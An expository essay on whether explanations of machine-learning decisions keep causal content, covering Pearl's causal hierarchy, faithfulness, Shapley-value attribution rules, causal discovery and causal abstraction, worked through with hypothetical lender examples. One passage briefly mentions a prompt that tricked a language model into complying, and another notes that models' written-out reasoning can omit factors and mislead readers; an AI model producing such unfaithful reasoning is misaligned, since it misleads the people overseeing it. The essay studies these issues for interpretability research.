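# Can explanations of machine decisions keep their causal content when translated between humans and machines?

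## What causal content is and where translation comes in

Explainable AI, also called interpretability, is the branch of computer science concerned with explaining to people why a machine-learning model gave the output it did. The output may be a loan refusal, a diagnosis, a forecast that a prisoner will reoffend, or a page of text. The explanation may be a sentence, a list of scores or a highlighted picture. People usually want to know what the decision depended on so that they can contest it, correct it or predict the next one. It is an open question how much of that information an explanation short enough to read can convey, and how well a person's own concepts can be translated into a form the machine can use.

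Most of the models in question are neural networks, which do arithmetic in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function and passes the new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is that layer's activation. A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. It produces whole answers by adding a likely word and repeating the computation.

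As a post by the Stanford AI Lab points out, researchers have ground-truth knowledge of the causal relations between all the components of such a network and can step through its arithmetic one operation at a time. The post describes something of a paradox, because these steps don't answer the questions that made people ask for an explanation, such as whether the model treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make the same point about brains. They imagine a science of the mind that could record and alter a living creature's neural activity at will, and note that many authors have argued that good explanations of thought would still be a long way off. Researchers do have that access to artificial networks, limited only by computing resources.

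Sarkar (2022) argues in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that a full listing of a model's weights and activations lacks translation "from the language of computation to the language of practice". A neurologist, for example, has to be able to fit the result into a diagnosis. Translation also compresses. Too much information overwhelms the reader, so the length of a useful explanation is limited. Because that limit stays fixed while models keep growing, the compression becomes more severe. Any explanation short of the full listing also omits part of what went into the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) take the same view in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, writing that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so "by definition loses information".

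An explanation can leave out detail without misrepresenting causes. Sarkar gives the example of the equations of fluid flow, which ignore individual particles and still describe much of what fluids do. Or suppose that a network with a billion weights only checks whether one number is larger than another. A one-line explanation of it would omit nearly all of the arithmetic and still get every question about the input right. How much detail an explanation drops is therefore separate from how much it gets wrong about causes. Sarkar's argument shows that the dropped detail must grow with the size of the model, but leaves open whether errors about causes must grow too.

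### Causal models and three kinds of question

An explanation's causal content is what it implies about how changing something would affect the decision. Geiger and colleagues adopt a similar standard from the philosopher James Woodward, under which a causal explanation identifies what made a difference to the outcome and helps people answer "what-if-things-were-different" questions.

To state such content exactly, researchers use structural causal models, a tool that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. The definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give has four parts. There are background variables U, whose values come from outside the model, and a probability distribution P(U) over them. There are further variables V, whose values arise inside the model. And for every variable in V there is a function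 that computes it from its direct causes:

v_i ← f_i(pa_i, u_i)

Here pa_i stands for the values of the direct causes of V_i that are in V, and u_i for the relevant background. The arrow runs only from cause to effect, so changing a cause changes its effect, but changing the effect directly does not change the cause.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function that normally computes X with the constant x and leaves all the other functions unchanged. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as removing every arrow that points into X in a diagram of the model. The definition applies directly to computing systems. Geiger and colleagues use a circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. One gate compares the first two inputs and outputs B1, which is 1 if they are equal and 0 if not. A second gate compares the last two inputs in the same way and outputs B2,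 and a final gate compares B1 with B2 and outputs C. If all four inputs are 0, then B1, B2 and C are all 1. Setting B2 to 0 from outside changes C to 0, although no input has changed, and the last two inputs no longer affect C.

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts the questions that one can put to such a model into three levels:

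- Association, P(y | x). What does seeing X tell me about Y? (What does a symptom tell a doctor about a disease?)
- Intervention, P(y | do(x)). What happens to Y if I do X? (If I take aspirin, will my headache go away?)
- Counterfactual, P(y_x | x′, y′). Given what in fact happened, what would Y have been had X been different? (Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?)

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels the same three activities seeing, doing and imagining.

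A worked example by Bareinboim and colleagues shows how much the answers can differ. A quarter of a population has a natural resistance to some disease. Of these resistant people, 95 percent have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors prescribe a drug to 90 percent of patients with high blood pressure and 10 percent of the others. All resistant patients who take the drug survive, and all non-resistant patients who take it die. Without the drug, 70 percent of the resistant and 30 percent of the non-resistant survive.

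If a health official gave the drug to everyone, 25 percent of patients would survive, against 40 percent if nobody got it, so on average the drug lowers survival. Someone who only observes will see 74 percent of the treated patients survive and only 32 percent of the untreated, and may well conclude that the drug helps. The treated patients do better because doctors mostly give the drug to people who already had good chances. According to the model, about 2 percent of the untreated patients who died would have lived had they taken the drug. No experiment could measure that number directly, because patients who have died untreated can't then be given the drug.

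Information from a lower level usually cannot settle a question at a higher one. In Pearl's examples, a shop cannot tell from its sales records alone what would happen if it doubled a price, and a drug trial does not show how the treated patients would have fared without treatment. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that, for almost all structural causal models, data from one level do not determine the answers to questions at higher levels. Answering those questions requires some knowledge of the model's functions, or assumptions about them.

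### A lender with one rule

Suppose a lender's model approves every applicant with a high income and refuses all the others. The application form also has a field for a steady job, but the model doesn't use it. In the lender's data, half of the population has both a steady job and a high income, and the other half has neither.

Start with association. Among past applicants, a steady job predicts approval perfectly. A person who had only the forms and the decisions could not tell whether the model goes by income, by the job, or by both together, because all three rules would have produced exactly the same records. An experiment on the inputs separates them. Change the job field on a form, leave the income alone, and the decision stays the same for every applicant; with the job field set to "yes" across the board, the model still approves half of the population. Change the income field, and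 the decision flips. Income is therefore a cause inside the model, meaning something on which the output depends, and the job is not. (The edited form, with a steady job and a low income, matches nobody in the data.)

If a steady job is the source of an approved applicant's income, as seems likely, then an applicant who lost the job would lose the income too, and the model would reject the application. The job is therefore a cause of approval in the world, by way of income, even though the model doesn't use it in its calculation. The lender's records do not establish this, because they could look exactly the same if some third factor brought people both the job and the income. In that case, losing the job might change nothing.

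So the sentence "you were approved because you have a steady job" is false as a report on the model but quite possibly true about the applicant's life. Which reading matters depends on who is asking. An auditor checking whether the model uses employment data needs to know the causes inside the model, while a refused applicant deciding whether to look for steady work needs to know the causes in the world. Much confusion about explanations comes from failing to distinguish these two kinds of cause. The Stanford AI Lab's post also separates them, listing interventions on a model's inputs apart from interventions on the process that generates the data.

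### The same questions inside a network

Pearl's levels apply to activations as well as to application forms. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what it takes for interpretability claims to generalise, applies them to a language model that refuses some requests. At the level of association, researchers ask whether certain activations correlate with refusal. If they do, researchers can use that layer to predict whether the model is about to refuse, but the layer may not cause the refusal, since something in an earlier layer might drive both. At the level of intervention, researchers overwrite the activation and watch whether the rate of refusal changes. A change shows that the activation affects refusal on the prompts they tried, but not that it is the only one that does. At the counterfactual level, they take one prompt that a user used to trick the model into complying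 and ask what change to the activation would have made the model refuse.

Joshi and colleagues regard most counterfactual claims about language models as unverifiable at present, even though a network, unlike the dead patient, can process the same prompt again with one activation altered. Such a claim must specify which other variables stay fixed. That requires a structural model of the network, which researchers seldom have in terms that a person could follow.

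The levels also help in judging a popular tool, the sparse autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an autoencoder as a network trained to reproduce its own input after passing it through a restricted internal code. A sparse autoencoder does this to the activations of a language model, with the restriction that only a few of its many units may be active at once. Many of the units turn out to match something recognisable, such as a place or a grammatical pattern, and researchers label them by looking at the texts on which they are most active. But the training rewards only accurate reproduction, and the labels are added afterwards, based on association. A label that predicts well when a unit is active may still capture only something that happens to accompany what the unit does.

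Researchers often seem to slip from one level to another. In a pilot count of 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of models, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supported. They graded the claims largely by their verbs ("encodes", "mediates"), so the figure measures loose wording. They do not conclude that half of the findings are wrong.

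### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the model's output, and plausible if it convinces a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on distinguishing the two. For example, we would expect a bank to approve people because they have steady jobs, but that explanation is wrong about the lender's model. Their example is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

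An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words on which a model supposedly relied. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People who use it will do better at their task because the sensible-looking highlights go with the correct answers, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any answer. People also cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the explanation.

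Researchers therefore look for tests, and these start from somewhat different ideas of what faithfulness is. *State over Tokens* (2025) ties it to causes directly: a faithful explanation accurately reflects the true causal process behind the output. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes something easier to measure, namely that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. A lot then hangs on which inputs count as related. The rule "this lender approves people with steady jobs" predicts every decision in the lender's data, and it fails on the first applicant who has a steady job and a low income. (Existing measures of faithfulness can also disagree with one another, as the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes.)

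If faithfulness is all or nothing, an explanation that leaves causes out probably can't be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation loses information, so there will always be some input on which it disagrees with the model, and critics will always be able to find one. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and neighbourhood of inputs. This graded notion seems more workable, provided that whoever uses it names the neighbourhood. Otherwise, "mostly faithful" could describe the steady-job rule, which is right about every applicant the lender has ever seen.

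### Two directions and two ways to fail

Nearly everything so far concerns translation from the machine's computation into human terms. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) notes that the usual notion of intelligibility covers only this direction, and asks what happens when a person, such as a scientist working with the machine, has something to communicate to it. Ayonrinde (2025), in *Position*, reframes interpretability as a problem of communication in both directions. Anyone who starts from a word and looks for its counterpart among the activations is translating from human concepts to the machine. For example, an engineer who wants to stop a network from relying on applicants' employment must first find what in the network, if anything, corresponds to "steady job".

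Translation has to preserve meaning in both directions. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) argues that people and machines can communicate in symbols only where a human name keeps its meaning when attached to a machine's concept. That may be hard to achieve. For example, a colour-blind observer cannot tell apart certain wavelengths that are among the causes of an image. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) proposes that a translation is sound if it links symbols that belong to the same objects, as "red" and the Latin "rubrum" do. Whether such a translation keeps causal content depends on which objects are considered. In the lender's data, "has a steady job" and "has a high income" apply to exactly the same people, so a translation that swapped them would meet this criterion for every recorded applicant. But it would be wrong about what the model does if somebody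 edited a form so that only one description was true.

That translation fails because it states something false about causes. A translation can also fail by saying too little to be useful. "The model considered the information in your application" is true of the lender, but nobody can act on it. Sarkar draws a similar distinction for models in general, calling a model incomplete if it merely lacks some feature of the thing it represents and incorrect if it represents that feature as absent. *State over Tokens* reports both problems in the reasoning that language models write out before their answers, which may omit factors that affected the answer and may mislead a person who reads it at face value.

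The line between the two is less firm in practice, because readers draw conclusions from what an explanation leaves out. A second lender's model might require both a high income and a clean repayment record. A refusal letter that mentions only the applicant's low income contains no false statement. But if an applicant with old defaults takes low income to be the only cause, finds better-paid work and applies again, the lender will refuse them again.

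## What explanations built from inputs and outputs leave out

Many explanation methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. They run the model on many inputs, compare the outputs, and calculate how much each input feature contributed to a decision. The result is often a feature attribution, a list that gives each feature's contribution as a number. A bank could attach such a list to every loan refusal without knowing anything about the layers of its network.

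Different methods often produce different lists for the same decision. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical rankings would score 1). They trace much of the disagreement to mathematical choices that users rarely see, and they conclude that every method makes assumptions. For the popular methods that use Shapley values, the most important choice is often how to define a feature's absence.

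### How Shapley values divide up a decision

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint cost or gain among the players of a game. In an explanation, the features take the place of the players, and the amount to divide is the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output. Start from the average, reveal the features of the case one at a time, and record how far the expected output moves at each step. A feature revealed late may move it very little, simply because an earlier one already has. The method therefore averages over all possible orders:

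φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φ_i is the share of feature i, N is the set of all n features, and S is a set of features revealed before i. The fraction of factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The shares add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output, whatever values v takes for sets between the empty set and N.

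The difficulty lies in v(S). A model can't process a form with empty fields, so somebody has to decide how to fill in the features outside S. Write f for the model, x for the case to explain and X for the features of a person drawn at random. Researchers have used at least these rules:

- Condition on the data, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Average the output over the people on record who share the known values.
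- Break the correlation, v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. Keep the known values and draw the others from the whole population, regardless of whether the two go together.
- Intervene in the world, v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. Give people the known values from outside, let the effects follow, and then average the output.

### One applicant and four calculations

Take the lender whose model approves applicants on income alone, in a population where half the people have both a steady job and a high income and the other half have neither. Count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. The average output is then 1/2. An applicant with a steady job and a high income gets an output of 1, which leaves 1/2 to divide between the two features. With two features there are two orders, so each term has a weight of 1/2:

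φ_income = ½ [v({income}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({income, job}) − v({job})]

φ_job = ½ [v({job}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({income, job}) − v({income})]

Three of the four values are the same under every rule. With nothing known, v(∅) = 1/2. With both features known, v({income, job}) = 1. Since the model approves everybody with a high income, v({income}) = 1. Only v({job}), the expected output when all we know is that the applicant has a steady job, depends on the rule.

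Suppose we condition on the data. Everyone on record with a steady job also has a high income, so v({job}) = 1. Income and the job each get ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4, so the job receives half of the credit even though the model does not use it.

We can break the correlation by writing "yes" in the job field and drawing the income from the whole population, where half of the incomes are high. Then v({job}) = 1/2, so income gets ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − ½) = 1/2 and the job gets ½(½ − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.

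An intervention in the world means giving people steady jobs, and its result depends on how jobs and incomes affect one another. If jobs cause incomes, everybody's income becomes high, v({job}) = 1, and the shares are 1/4 each. But perhaps incomes cause jobs, because only people with money can afford the training that employers ask for. Then handing out jobs leaves incomes as they were, v({job}) = 1/2, and the shares are 1/2 for income and 0 for the job. (The same holds if some third factor brings people both.)

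| Rule for filling in the missing income | v({job}) | Share of income | Share of job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the data | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Break the correlation | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Intervene in the world, jobs cause incomes | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Intervene in the world, incomes cause jobs | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The two interventions in the world use the same model and the same data but give different results. More records of the same kind wouldn't show which result is right. The missing causal structure has to come from another source, such as an experiment or what economists know about the labour market.

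The table also shows that one number can mean different things. A share of 1/4 for the job may mean only that steady jobs and approvals occur together in the records, or it may mean that getting a job would help an applicant get approved. Someone who receives the finished list can't tell which.

### The case for breaking the correlation

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that breaking the correlation is the right rule for explaining a model. Their opening example is an abstract version of the lender example, with two features that always agree and a function that returns one of them. Conditioning gives the unused feature a share, so a nonzero share doesn't imply that the model depends on the feature.

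They distinguish a person's real features from the values entered into the model. The two normally match, but changing an entered value doesn't change the person or the other inputs. Typing "yes" in the job field doesn't give anyone a job or alter the income field. Intervening on a model's input is therefore the same operation as breaking its correlation with the other inputs. The only causal knowledge this requires is that the inputs cause the output, so nobody needs to know how jobs affect incomes.

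SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values, uses this rule more or less by accident. In 2017, its creators, Lundberg and Lee, defined v(S) by conditioning. Conditional averages are hard to compute, so the package approximated them by breaking the correlation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation should have been the definition from the start, and they object to later work that tried to improve SHAP by conditioning more accurately.

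They also ran numerical tests on linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of the features. They took a feature's correct share to be its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. Breaking the correlation came closer to this standard than conditioning did, both on simulated data with three and with ten features and on sensor recordings from smartphones. This result seems to be weak evidence by itself, because for a linear model the formula yields exactly that standard once the correlation is broken, so only sampling error could cause a discrepancy. The tests confirm that the rule measures what a model does with its inputs, but not that people should want to know this.

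For an auditor, "income 1/2, job 0" is the right answer, but the zero could be dangerous for an applicant who is thinking of leaving a steady job. The rule is also less realistic because it runs the model on combinations that may match nobody, such as a steady job with a low income.

Even for the auditor, the shares contain less than they seem to, because different decision rules can produce the same shares. Two more hypothetical lenders with the same population show this. The strict one approves only people who have both a steady job and a high income, and the lenient one approves anybody who has at least one of them. For an applicant who has both, with the correlation broken, v({income}) and v({job}) are both 1/2 at the strict lender, because the other field is "yes" half of the time. Each feature gets ½(½ − ½) + ½(1 − ½) = 1/4. At the lenient lender both values are 1, and each feature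 gets ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4. The attributions are identical, but if the applicant's form showed no steady job, the strict lender would refuse and the lenient one would still approve.

A cleverer formula may not solve this sort of problem. Sarpong and Commey summarise an impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) as a proof that no feature-attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. On their reading, whoever picks a method also picks which requirements to give up. The theorem concerns methods that assign scores to features, so one can still ask a definite question, such as whether this applicant would be approved without the job, and run the model on the edited form.

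### Putting the world's causes into the formula

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) reject the separation between entered numbers and real features. They use the rule that intervenes on the real features so that the shares include the features' effects on one another.

Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature and ignores the season. Two days are both 13 degrees, one in autumn and one in winter. If we break the correlation between season and temperature, both days get the same explanation. But people usually explain an event by comparing it with what is normal, and 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for autumn. Heskes and colleagues appeal to psychological work on this habit. Their rule gives the season credit for the temperatures it brings and changes the temperature's share accordingly.

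Four different causal structures can produce the same distribution of two features, one that a model uses and one that it ignores. The ignored feature may cause the used one, as season causes temperature, or the used feature may cause the ignored one. A hidden factor may cause both, or each may affect the other. Explanations that condition on a feature's value are the same for all four structures, and so are explanations that break the correlation between the features. Causal Shapley values give the ignored feature no credit when it is only an effect of the used one or shares a hidden cause with it, because changing it would then not change the model's output.

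Heskes and colleagues can also split each share into a direct effect, which comes from changing the model's input, and an indirect effect, which comes from changing other features in the world. If jobs cause incomes in the lender's data, the job's 1/4 is entirely indirect and the income's 1/4 is entirely direct. From this split, the auditor could see that the model doesn't use the job, and the applicant could see that the job matters anyway. This seems a clear improvement over a single number, but it still requires someone to know whether jobs cause incomes or incomes cause jobs.

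Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues proposed, use causal knowledge differently, by counting only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If jobs cause incomes, the only permitted order is job first, so the job gets v({job}) − v(∅) = 1/2 and income gets v({income, job}) − v({job}) = 0. The job gets all the credit even though the model uses only income. This badly misdescribes the model, though it may suit people who want to trace a chain of events back to its root, as Heskes and colleagues allow.

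They also object that asymmetric shares can change when the model and the data stay the same. Consider a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no inputs is "yes". When the output is 1, each input gets a share of 1/4. If we then declare that one input comes before the other in the causal order, with an effect of zero strength, the asymmetric shares are 0 for the earlier input and 1/2 for the later one.

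### When an effect of the outcome is among the features

Sometimes the trap is that a feature is a result of the very thing the model predicts. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who takes a blood glucose test for diabetes after ignoring the instruction to skip breakfast. The reading G follows the equation

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and U is random noise. Breakfast and diabetes are independent. Nevertheless, Shapley values that condition on the data count a heavy breakfast as evidence against diabetes.

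A reading of 130 shows why. We would expect a patient who ate nothing to read about 85 without diabetes and 125 with it, so 130 suggests diabetes. For a patient with C = 100, we would expect 125 without diabetes and 165 with it, so 130 suggests the patient is healthy. Once we know the reading, a bigger breakfast is evidence against diabetes, because the breakfast accounts for more of the sugar. Statisticians call a variable with two causes, such as this reading, a collider. Holding a collider fixed creates a correlation between its causes that wasn't there before.

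Martin and Haufe propose intervening on the other features instead of conditioning on them. They compare E[Y | X_j, do(S)] with E[Y | do(S)], where X_j is the feature to score and S is the context. When the glucose reading is set by intervention, breakfast and diabetes no longer influence it, and the share attributed to breakfast falls to zero. This method requires knowing what causes the reading, which observational data can't in general establish. They doubt that any combination of purely observational information could remove the error.

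Their zero is right about the disease but would be wrong about a diagnostic model. A good model given both the reading and the breakfast should lower its estimate after a heavy breakfast to correct the reading, and the negative share correctly reflects this adjustment. A developer debugging the model needs the negative share, but it would mislead a patient who took it as dietary advice. Sarpong and Commey call the confusion of attributions with causal effects a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. They write that most attribution methods compute associations relative to some reference distribution. These associations become causal only under assumptions about the data that researchers rarely state and that are even less often true.

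### Searching for the causes in the data

The methods so far either don't use the world's causal structure or need someone to supply it. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, try to learn part of that structure. Their intended user is an outside auditor who can submit inputs and read the outputs but can't see the model's workings, perhaps because the owner treats them as a trade secret.

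Auditors want explanations in terms that people use. The inputs of an image classifier are pixels, and changing one background pixel does nothing, while a different background or different lighting may change the answer. So the auditor chooses features such as "fluid in the lung" or "curved beak", but may miss a feature that matters. In a chest X-ray, a disease can produce several visible findings, so the output of a model that responds to only one of them will correlate with all of them.

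Sani and colleagues therefore use causal discovery, a family of algorithms that infer causal graphs from patterns of correlation. The auditor records the chosen features of many images, together with the model's output for each. The algorithm starts by linking every variable to every other, then deletes a link whenever a statistical test finds the two variables independent once some of the others are held fixed. Further rules turn some of the remaining links into arrows. An arrow from a feature to the output means the feature is a cause of the output. A double-headed arrow means a hidden factor affects both variables, and a small circle at the end of a link means the data don't settle whether that end has an arrowhead.

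Sani and colleagues show that when a hidden factor is at work, Janzing and colleagues' version of Shapley values, applied to human-level features, can assign a share of exactly zero to a feature that does affect the output. They apply their own method, which allows for hidden factors, to annotated photographs of birds and to chest X-rays for pneumonia.

Causal discovery assumes that every independence in the data reflects a missing causal link and not, for example, two effects that happen to cancel out. The lender's records break this assumption. Because job and income always agree, once we know one, the other doesn't help us predict approval. The tests would therefore justify deleting the link from job or the link from income equally well. To settle the question, an auditor would have to submit edited forms. Sani and colleagues accept that such simulated interventions, where they are possible,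 may be more informative than observation. This is harder for an image than for a form, since someone would have to add fluid to the picture of a lung without changing anything else.

### Whether an explanation can do without causes

Causal structure is hard to find, and explanations may not need it. Buijsman (2026) argues in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* that, strictly speaking, a model contains no causes for an explanation to report. A trained network approximates a mathematical function, and software in general is an abstract specification that many different machines can carry out. The electrical charges in a particular chip have causes and effects, but the function has none, just as 2 + 2 doesn't cause 4. Buijsman therefore wants to understand explanations of models by analogy with explanations in mathematics.

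He gives up less than one might expect, since he keeps what-if claims such as "had the income been low, the model would have refused", structural models, and even interventions. He argues that a change to a model's input can meet all four of Woodward's conditions for an intervention once we strike out the word "cause". But the what-if claims are the causal content of an explanation, whatever we call the relation behind them.

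Buijsman's account does lose the direction of explanation. We explain the refusal by the income, never the reverse, but an equation can be read either way. Some philosophers reply that a given input determines the output, while many different inputs could produce the same output. Buijsman finds this inadequate because existing tools calculate the nearest input that would have produced a chosen output, and with enough detail the what-if claims hold in both directions. He instead bases the direction on the order of execution. Any computer that runs the model must have the input before it can calculate the output, and overwriting the output afterwards won't change the input. As he says, this relies on causation in the physical machines. His account therefore still needs causes to give explanations a direction, even though he removed them from the model.

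Buijsman's view works well for some questions. Suppose a disease is more common among women than among men. A theorem shows that, apart from special cases, no risk score can then satisfy three common definitions of fairness all at once. This explains why a particular score fails to meet all three, and no change to the score's inputs would make the explanation better. But someone who wants to contest a decision needs the directed what-if claims. The argument also doesn't apply to causes in the world, such as jobs and incomes, because they aren't mathematical objects.

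Another defence is that explanations describe causes but don't have to describe them accurately. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as if they didn't attract one another, yet students who learn it still come to understand something about why gases behave as they do. Simplified explanations of networks might work the same way. LIME, a popular method, makes many small changes to an input and records how the network's output responds. It then fits a weighted sum that imitates the network for similar inputs, although the network itself doesn't compute a weighted sum.

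*Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) retells a well-known case in which LIME revealed that a network told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs in its training data had snow in them. This explanation is a crude account of the network's arithmetic, but it is all a developer needs to reject the classifier.

The comparison with physics supports leaving out factors that make little difference, but not crediting a factor that makes none, as conditioning does with the steady job. To find out whether an explanation omits minor factors or credits irrelevant ones, someone has to test what makes a difference, which means settling the causal question first. Physicists also know roughly when the gas law fails, while explanations of networks seldom come with such limits. Idealization therefore seems a good defence for a developer who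 wants the main pattern and can check it by experiment. It is a poor defence for an auditor looking for a forbidden feature, because a simplified explanation may omit that feature if its influence is small.

Zerilli's argument concerns people who need to judge whether a decision was justified. When a council bans tall buildings, people want to know the two or three considerations that mattered to the majority, not what happened in the councillors' brains. Zerilli argues that a machine that takes over an official's job should normally be held to the same standard. A brief explanation will often be good enough if it lets people predict what the system will do at least as well as an official's stated reasons let them predict the official.

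For a model that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, an explanation built from inputs and outputs might be a rule about the seriousness of the offence and the prisoner's age. Zerilli cites a tool that used 137 variables, but researchers could predict its ratings from little more than age and the number of previous convictions. If an explanation showed that a tool counted someone's Hispanic heritage against them, that person could challenge the rating without knowing how the tool computed it.

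This is a reasonable account of what a person needs to challenge a decision, but the standard is hard to apply. Zerilli concedes that it may be impossible to measure how well human reasons predict human decisions. A bigger question is which predictions count, and he includes predictions about inputs that may be new to the system. That requirement rules out explanations like the steady-job rule, because an explanation can predict reliably on unfamiliar inputs only if it gets the causes inside the model at least roughly right.

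Zerilli is more lenient in a case about race. A model rates prisoners by criminal history and age, which correlate with race, but race isn't one of its inputs. He grants that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading, but thinks it would still be valuable as long as it predicted the ratings. Whether such an explanation is acceptable depends on its use. A campaigner could learn from it which groups receive high ratings. But a court deciding whether race was an input would get the wrong answer, and an engineer trying to remove that input wouldn't find it.

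Zerilli also describes a case where a brief and accurate explanation is not enough. Doctors treat asthmatic patients with pneumonia more aggressively, which improves their chances, so a model trained on hospital records may link asthma with recovery even though asthma itself probably doesn't protect anyone. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" could then be short, predictive and faithful to the model. But a hospital that sent these patients home because of their low predicted risk would take away the treatment that had kept the risk low. The hospital would have to learn about the treatment's effect from the doctors, because the model's inputs and outputs alone wouldn't reveal it.

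## Formal conditions for mapping a machine's causes to human terms

The explanations discussed so far mostly used a model's own inputs, such as an income field or a glucose reading. People often prefer broader terms like "financial strength" or "general health", which each cover many states of a machine. Broader terms are also hard to avoid when describing a network's activations, since one layer may hold thousands of numbers. Researchers have worked out when a description that groups states in this way still gives correct answers to what-if questions. Their main concept is causal abstraction, a relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one.

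### Two routes to one result

To claim that a simple model is a causal abstraction of a detailed one, a researcher has to supply four things:

- the detailed model L, for example a network with one variable per neuron;
- the simple model H, whose few variables have human names;
- a map τ that turns states of L into states of H;
- a map ω that matches interventions on L with interventions on H.

The claim is true if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

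τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L_i is the detailed model after the intervention, and Run gives the values of all the variables once the intervention has taken effect. On the left, we intervene on the machine and describe the result in human terms. On the right, we describe the intervention in human terms and work out its effects in the simple model. The two results must match. Rubenstein and colleagues introduced this requirement in 2017 under the name "exact transformation". Their version allows for chance, so the two results must have the same probabilities.

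Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, illustrate the requirement with an election. There are 99 voters, and a campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for every vote. The simple model has only a variable for which side won and the vote totals of three groups. Within each group, all members react to the advertisements in the same way. If the only interventions are to run or drop advertisements, intervening before or after simplifying the model gives the same result. But if somebody forces voter 3 to vote yes, it is unclear which intervention on the simple model should match, because fixing one vote doesn't fix the group's total. The simple model is exact only for particular interventions, and anyone who relies on it needs to know which ones.

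Beckers and Halpern think that exact transformation is too permissive, because a convenient choice of probabilities or of ω can make two quite different models look alike. They propose a series of stricter definitions, which compare the models without probabilities, derive ω from τ so it can't be chosen separately, and include all potential interventions. They expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful version in practice. It sorts the detailed variables into separate groups, one for each human term, and calculates each term only from its own group.

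Geiger and colleagues show how this works for a small network. In their circuit, B1 records whether the first two inputs are equal, B2 does the same for the last two, and C records whether B1 equals B2. They build a network of thirteen variables that behaves in the same way. Two of its hidden units compute max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1). Both units are 0 if the first two inputs are equal, and otherwise one is positive, so the map sets B1 to 1 when the units are equal and to 0 when they differ. Another pair of units gives B2 in the same way, and the sign of the output gives C. The four units of the next layer match nothing in the circuit, so the map ignores them.

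We can then overwrite the first pair of units with the values they have on an input whose first two numbers differ, and the output will change as the circuit predicts for B1 = 0. The sentence "the network checks each pair for equality and then compares the results" therefore correctly predicts the effects of such interventions. But the definition that Geiger and colleagues use covers only interventions that keep to what happens on real inputs. No input makes both units of a pair positive, so the definition doesn't guarantee that the prediction would hold if someone forced both units to 5.

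### When one term covers different effects

A lender's model might hold two non-negative numbers, an applicant's salary a and savings b, both in tens of thousands. The human term is "total funds", T = a + b. The model calculates the score a + 3b, which weights savings three times as heavily as salary.

Suppose an applicant's score is a + 3b, where b is savings, a is all other funds, and T = a + b is the total. The score equals T + 2b, so it still depends on b when we set T to 4. An applicant with no savings scores 4, one with only savings scores 12, and others score something in between. If the pass mark is 8, the advice "bring your total funds up to 4" works only for people with savings of at least 2. If the score is instead 2a + 2b, it equals 2T, so setting T to 4 gives 8 however the applicant divides the money.

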